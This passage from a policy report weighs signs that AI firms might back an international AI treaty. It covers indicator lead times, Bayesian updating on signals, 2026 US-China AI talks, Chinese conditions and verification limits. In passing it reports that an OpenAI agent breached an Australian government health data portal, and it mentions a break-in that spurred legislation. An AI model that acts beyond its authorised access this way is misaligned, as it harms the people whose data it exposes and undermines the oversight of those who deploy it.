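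| Loss of a company's lead | Epoch AI's capability scores; company revenue | With major releases; quarterly | The firm's best model trails a rival's for a full year | About a year (judgment; no past case) | A short gap before the firm's next release |
| Loss of a country's lead | Epoch AI's gap between American and Chinese models | With major releases | The gap stays below three months for a year | 2 to 8 years (banks, DuPont) | A Chinese model that matches American ones on one test |
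| Shrinking margins | Gross margins in published accounts | Quarterly, for firms that publish them | Below 50 percent for four quarters, with no shortage of chips | 7 to 9 years (DuPont) | A quarter of unusually expensive computing |
| Legal liability | Court judgments; insurers' exclusions | Continuously; yearly | Foreign judgments above 10 percent of annual revenue that the firm cannot escape | 3 to 6 years (reactor builders) | One large settlement |
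| Many national laws | Bills and enacted laws | Daily while legislatures sit | A national law that limits training and leaves foreign rivals free | 3 to 6 years (banks, exporters) | A rising count of AI bills |

In the incident row, the shortest interval is from the ozone hole to DuPont's request, and the longest is from the Torrey Canyon spill to the tanker treaty. The reactor builders never changed position, so their row gives the time from the opening of the industry to an American liability cap and then to an international one. For exporters, the interval starts in 1988, when their campaign against the bribery law had largely failed.

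These lead times overlap because several conditions were often present at once. For example, two rows include a lead time taken from the American banks' change of position.

The intervals could be too short or too long. They come mostly from industries that eventually changed position, which makes change look faster than it is. But AI firms may react faster than chemical companies did, since OpenAI asked for national law only 50 days after disclosing its part in the break-in. An outsider who waited several years because past industries took that long could easily miss the change in position.

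The thresholds are meant to exclude events that have already happened without moving a firm toward a treaty. Anthropic's 2025 copyright settlement cost a third of that year's revenue, yet the company did not ask for international protection. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so an AI incident has already crossed a border. Kyle Chan, now at the Brookings Institution, gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like that abroad would meet the threshold, but a portal breach alone would not.

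### How much one sign should change an estimate

Suppose an outsider starts with a 10 percent chance that a given firm will back a binding treaty within a year. If that chance stayed the same every year, the average wait would be ten years. Suppose also that a certain sign appears 60 percent of the time when a firm is about to turn, and 20 percent of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability after the sign appears:

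(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%

In 1,000 such cases, the firm would come to favor binding rules again in 100, and the sign would appear in 60 of those. The sign would also appear in 180 of the 900 cases where the firm did not change its position. The firm would therefore change its position in 60 of the 240 cases with the sign, so even after a fairly good sign, it is three times as likely not to change.

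A missing sign is also evidence. If an outsider has looked properly and found nothing, the probability of a turn falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent. False alarms make a sign weaker evidence. If a sign appeared 40 percent of the time without a turn, seeing it would raise the estimate only to 14 percent.

The 60 and 20 percent figures are assumptions. The 20 percent figure is especially uncertain because the historical cases mostly leave out industries that never changed position.

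### Two signs from one event

Suppose a second sign appears in the same month, also with a 60 percent chance of appearing if a turn is coming and a 20 percent chance if not. If the two signs were independent, the probability of a turn would rise from 10 percent to 25 percent after one sign and 50 percent after both.

But in 2026 a single break-in prompted a bill to ban superintelligence and also became evidence in the eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI. If the lawsuits always followed the bill, whether or not a firm was about to turn, they would add no information and the estimate should stay at 25 percent. In practice they may add some. Suppose that once the bill has appeared, the lawsuits follow 80 percent of the time before a turn and 70 percent of the time otherwise. The estimate then rises from 25 to about 28 percent.

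The same problem affects several rows of the table. A strong Chinese model could, within a few months, shrink the American lead and lower prices, which would reduce margins. An outsider who treated those as three separate signs could become very confident because of one product release.

### What Washington has ruled out

Even if a company supported a treaty, governments would still have to negotiate it, and the US government says it does not want to. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that his government opposed and would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the day before that international frameworks were overdue.

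Treasury Secretary Bessent gave a narrower reason in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points out that his objection might weaken if China agreed to cooperate. That reading is optimistic because Trump's objection in Shenzhen did not depend on what China did.

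The US government is meanwhile building up its own voluntary arrangement. Its new Super Intelligence Force, headed by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has met AI developers to discuss carrying out the accord they signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance.

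### The talks with China

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May. Bessent said at the time that the governments wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. An agreement to do that would restrict who can obtain a model but might not limit what OpenAI or DeepSeek could train.

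At their September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese leaders added the incident channel and planned another round of talks for November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that both steps were part of an eight-point consensus and that the summit also dealt with tariffs. The countries' trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027, so a trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks too.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI risks, but China's official account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how their understanding on military decisions would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi reached a similar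 understanding with President Biden about nuclear weapons in 2024, and little further cooperation followed.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, a move China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Sommet Trump-Xi-Poutine* (2026) gives the summit dates as December 14 and 15 and reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration in Shenzhen telling the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction. The declaration does not suggest much enthusiasm for strong international bodies, though a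 court differs from an AI inspectorate.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What China would probably ask for

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published two conditions: the talks should separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules also bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress treats these conditions as a probable signal of the government's position.

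The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition. The government has already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI under a licensing system it has not published, while exempting Chinese open-weight models. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. Beijing could reply that a secret system proves little and that the audits are more than a year away. The exemption also gives American firms grounds to complain of unequal treatment, though Washington could end the exemption without China's consent.

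The first condition would be harder to meet. Washington calls its chip controls a security measure, while Beijing calls them an attempt to hold back a competitor. A definition narrow enough for both governments to accept might cover AI help with biological weapons but leave out most of what Amodei wants to slow down.

China's position in the race is another obstacle. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. A threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also support the Chinese claim that safety talks are meant to contain China. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more pessimistic and rates China's willingness to make and keep strong safety commitments as low.

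The Center for American Progress sees some self-interest on the Chinese side, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The party probably thinks an American laboratory is the most likely source of one. The think tank also reports that China has suggested joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which is more specific than anything in the Shenzhen accounts.

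### Checking compliance

How hard a treaty is to verify depends on what it requires or limits. Other countries can test a model once its developer has released it, and they can download an open-weight model and examine it directly. A duty to test models before release would therefore leave them at least some evidence to check. A limit on training or internal use would be much harder to police, because the developer can keep the model inside its own data centers.

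Inspectors might count chips or measure a data center's electricity use, but neither would show whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers. To find out, inspectors would need access to records that companies guard as trade secrets and governments may regard as matters of national security. CFCs were easier to police because they were physical goods made in large plants, so governments could track their production and trade.

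Even the incident channel needs some of this machinery. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then agree on which incidents to pass on and assign technical staff to do it. If they did, each government would be receiving reports from its own developers, which a treaty would also require.

Weak verification makes a treaty less attractive to a firm. Suppose that, in the decision rule, the treaty is worth 80 to the firm if China complies and 50 if China cheats. A firm that puts the chance of compliance at 90 percent values the treaty at 77 and prefers it if it thinks a strict national law is more than 57.5 percent likely. A firm that puts the chance at 40 percent values the treaty at 62 and prefers it only if it thinks the national law is more than 95 percent likely. Progress on verification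 could therefore bring a firm closer to supporting a treaty even if nothing else changed.

### Whether companies or governments move first

In the past cases, governments usually moved first. Britain asked for new laws on oil spills before the tanker owners wrote their scheme, and Congress asked for international talks before the exporters and banks supported them. DuPont asked for a global limit a year before the Montreal Protocol, but governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention, and DuPont's scientists expected strict American rules. The main exception is the reactor builders, who wanted protection from the start.

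OpenAI also spoke first in 2023, when it proposed an international inspection authority, but no government took up the idea.

The Center for American Progress suggests that important groups may not engage with pacing until Washington or Beijing makes it a priority, or at least a possibility. This seems plausible for American companies, which have little reason to use money and political goodwill on a treaty that the president has rejected. It is even more plausible for Chinese developers, who are usually silent on foreign policy.

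Reuters, cited by the Center for American Progress, reported before the September talks that the US government had raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. If the laboratories did that for a year or two, governments might write the same duties into a treaty, as happened with the tanker owners' scheme, or they might decide that the voluntary version was good enough.

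An outsider should therefore watch governments at least as closely as companies. A clause in a federal AI law directing the president to seek an international agreement would be an important sign, as similar instructions were in the cases of the banks and exporters. So would a definition of a security threat that both countries published.
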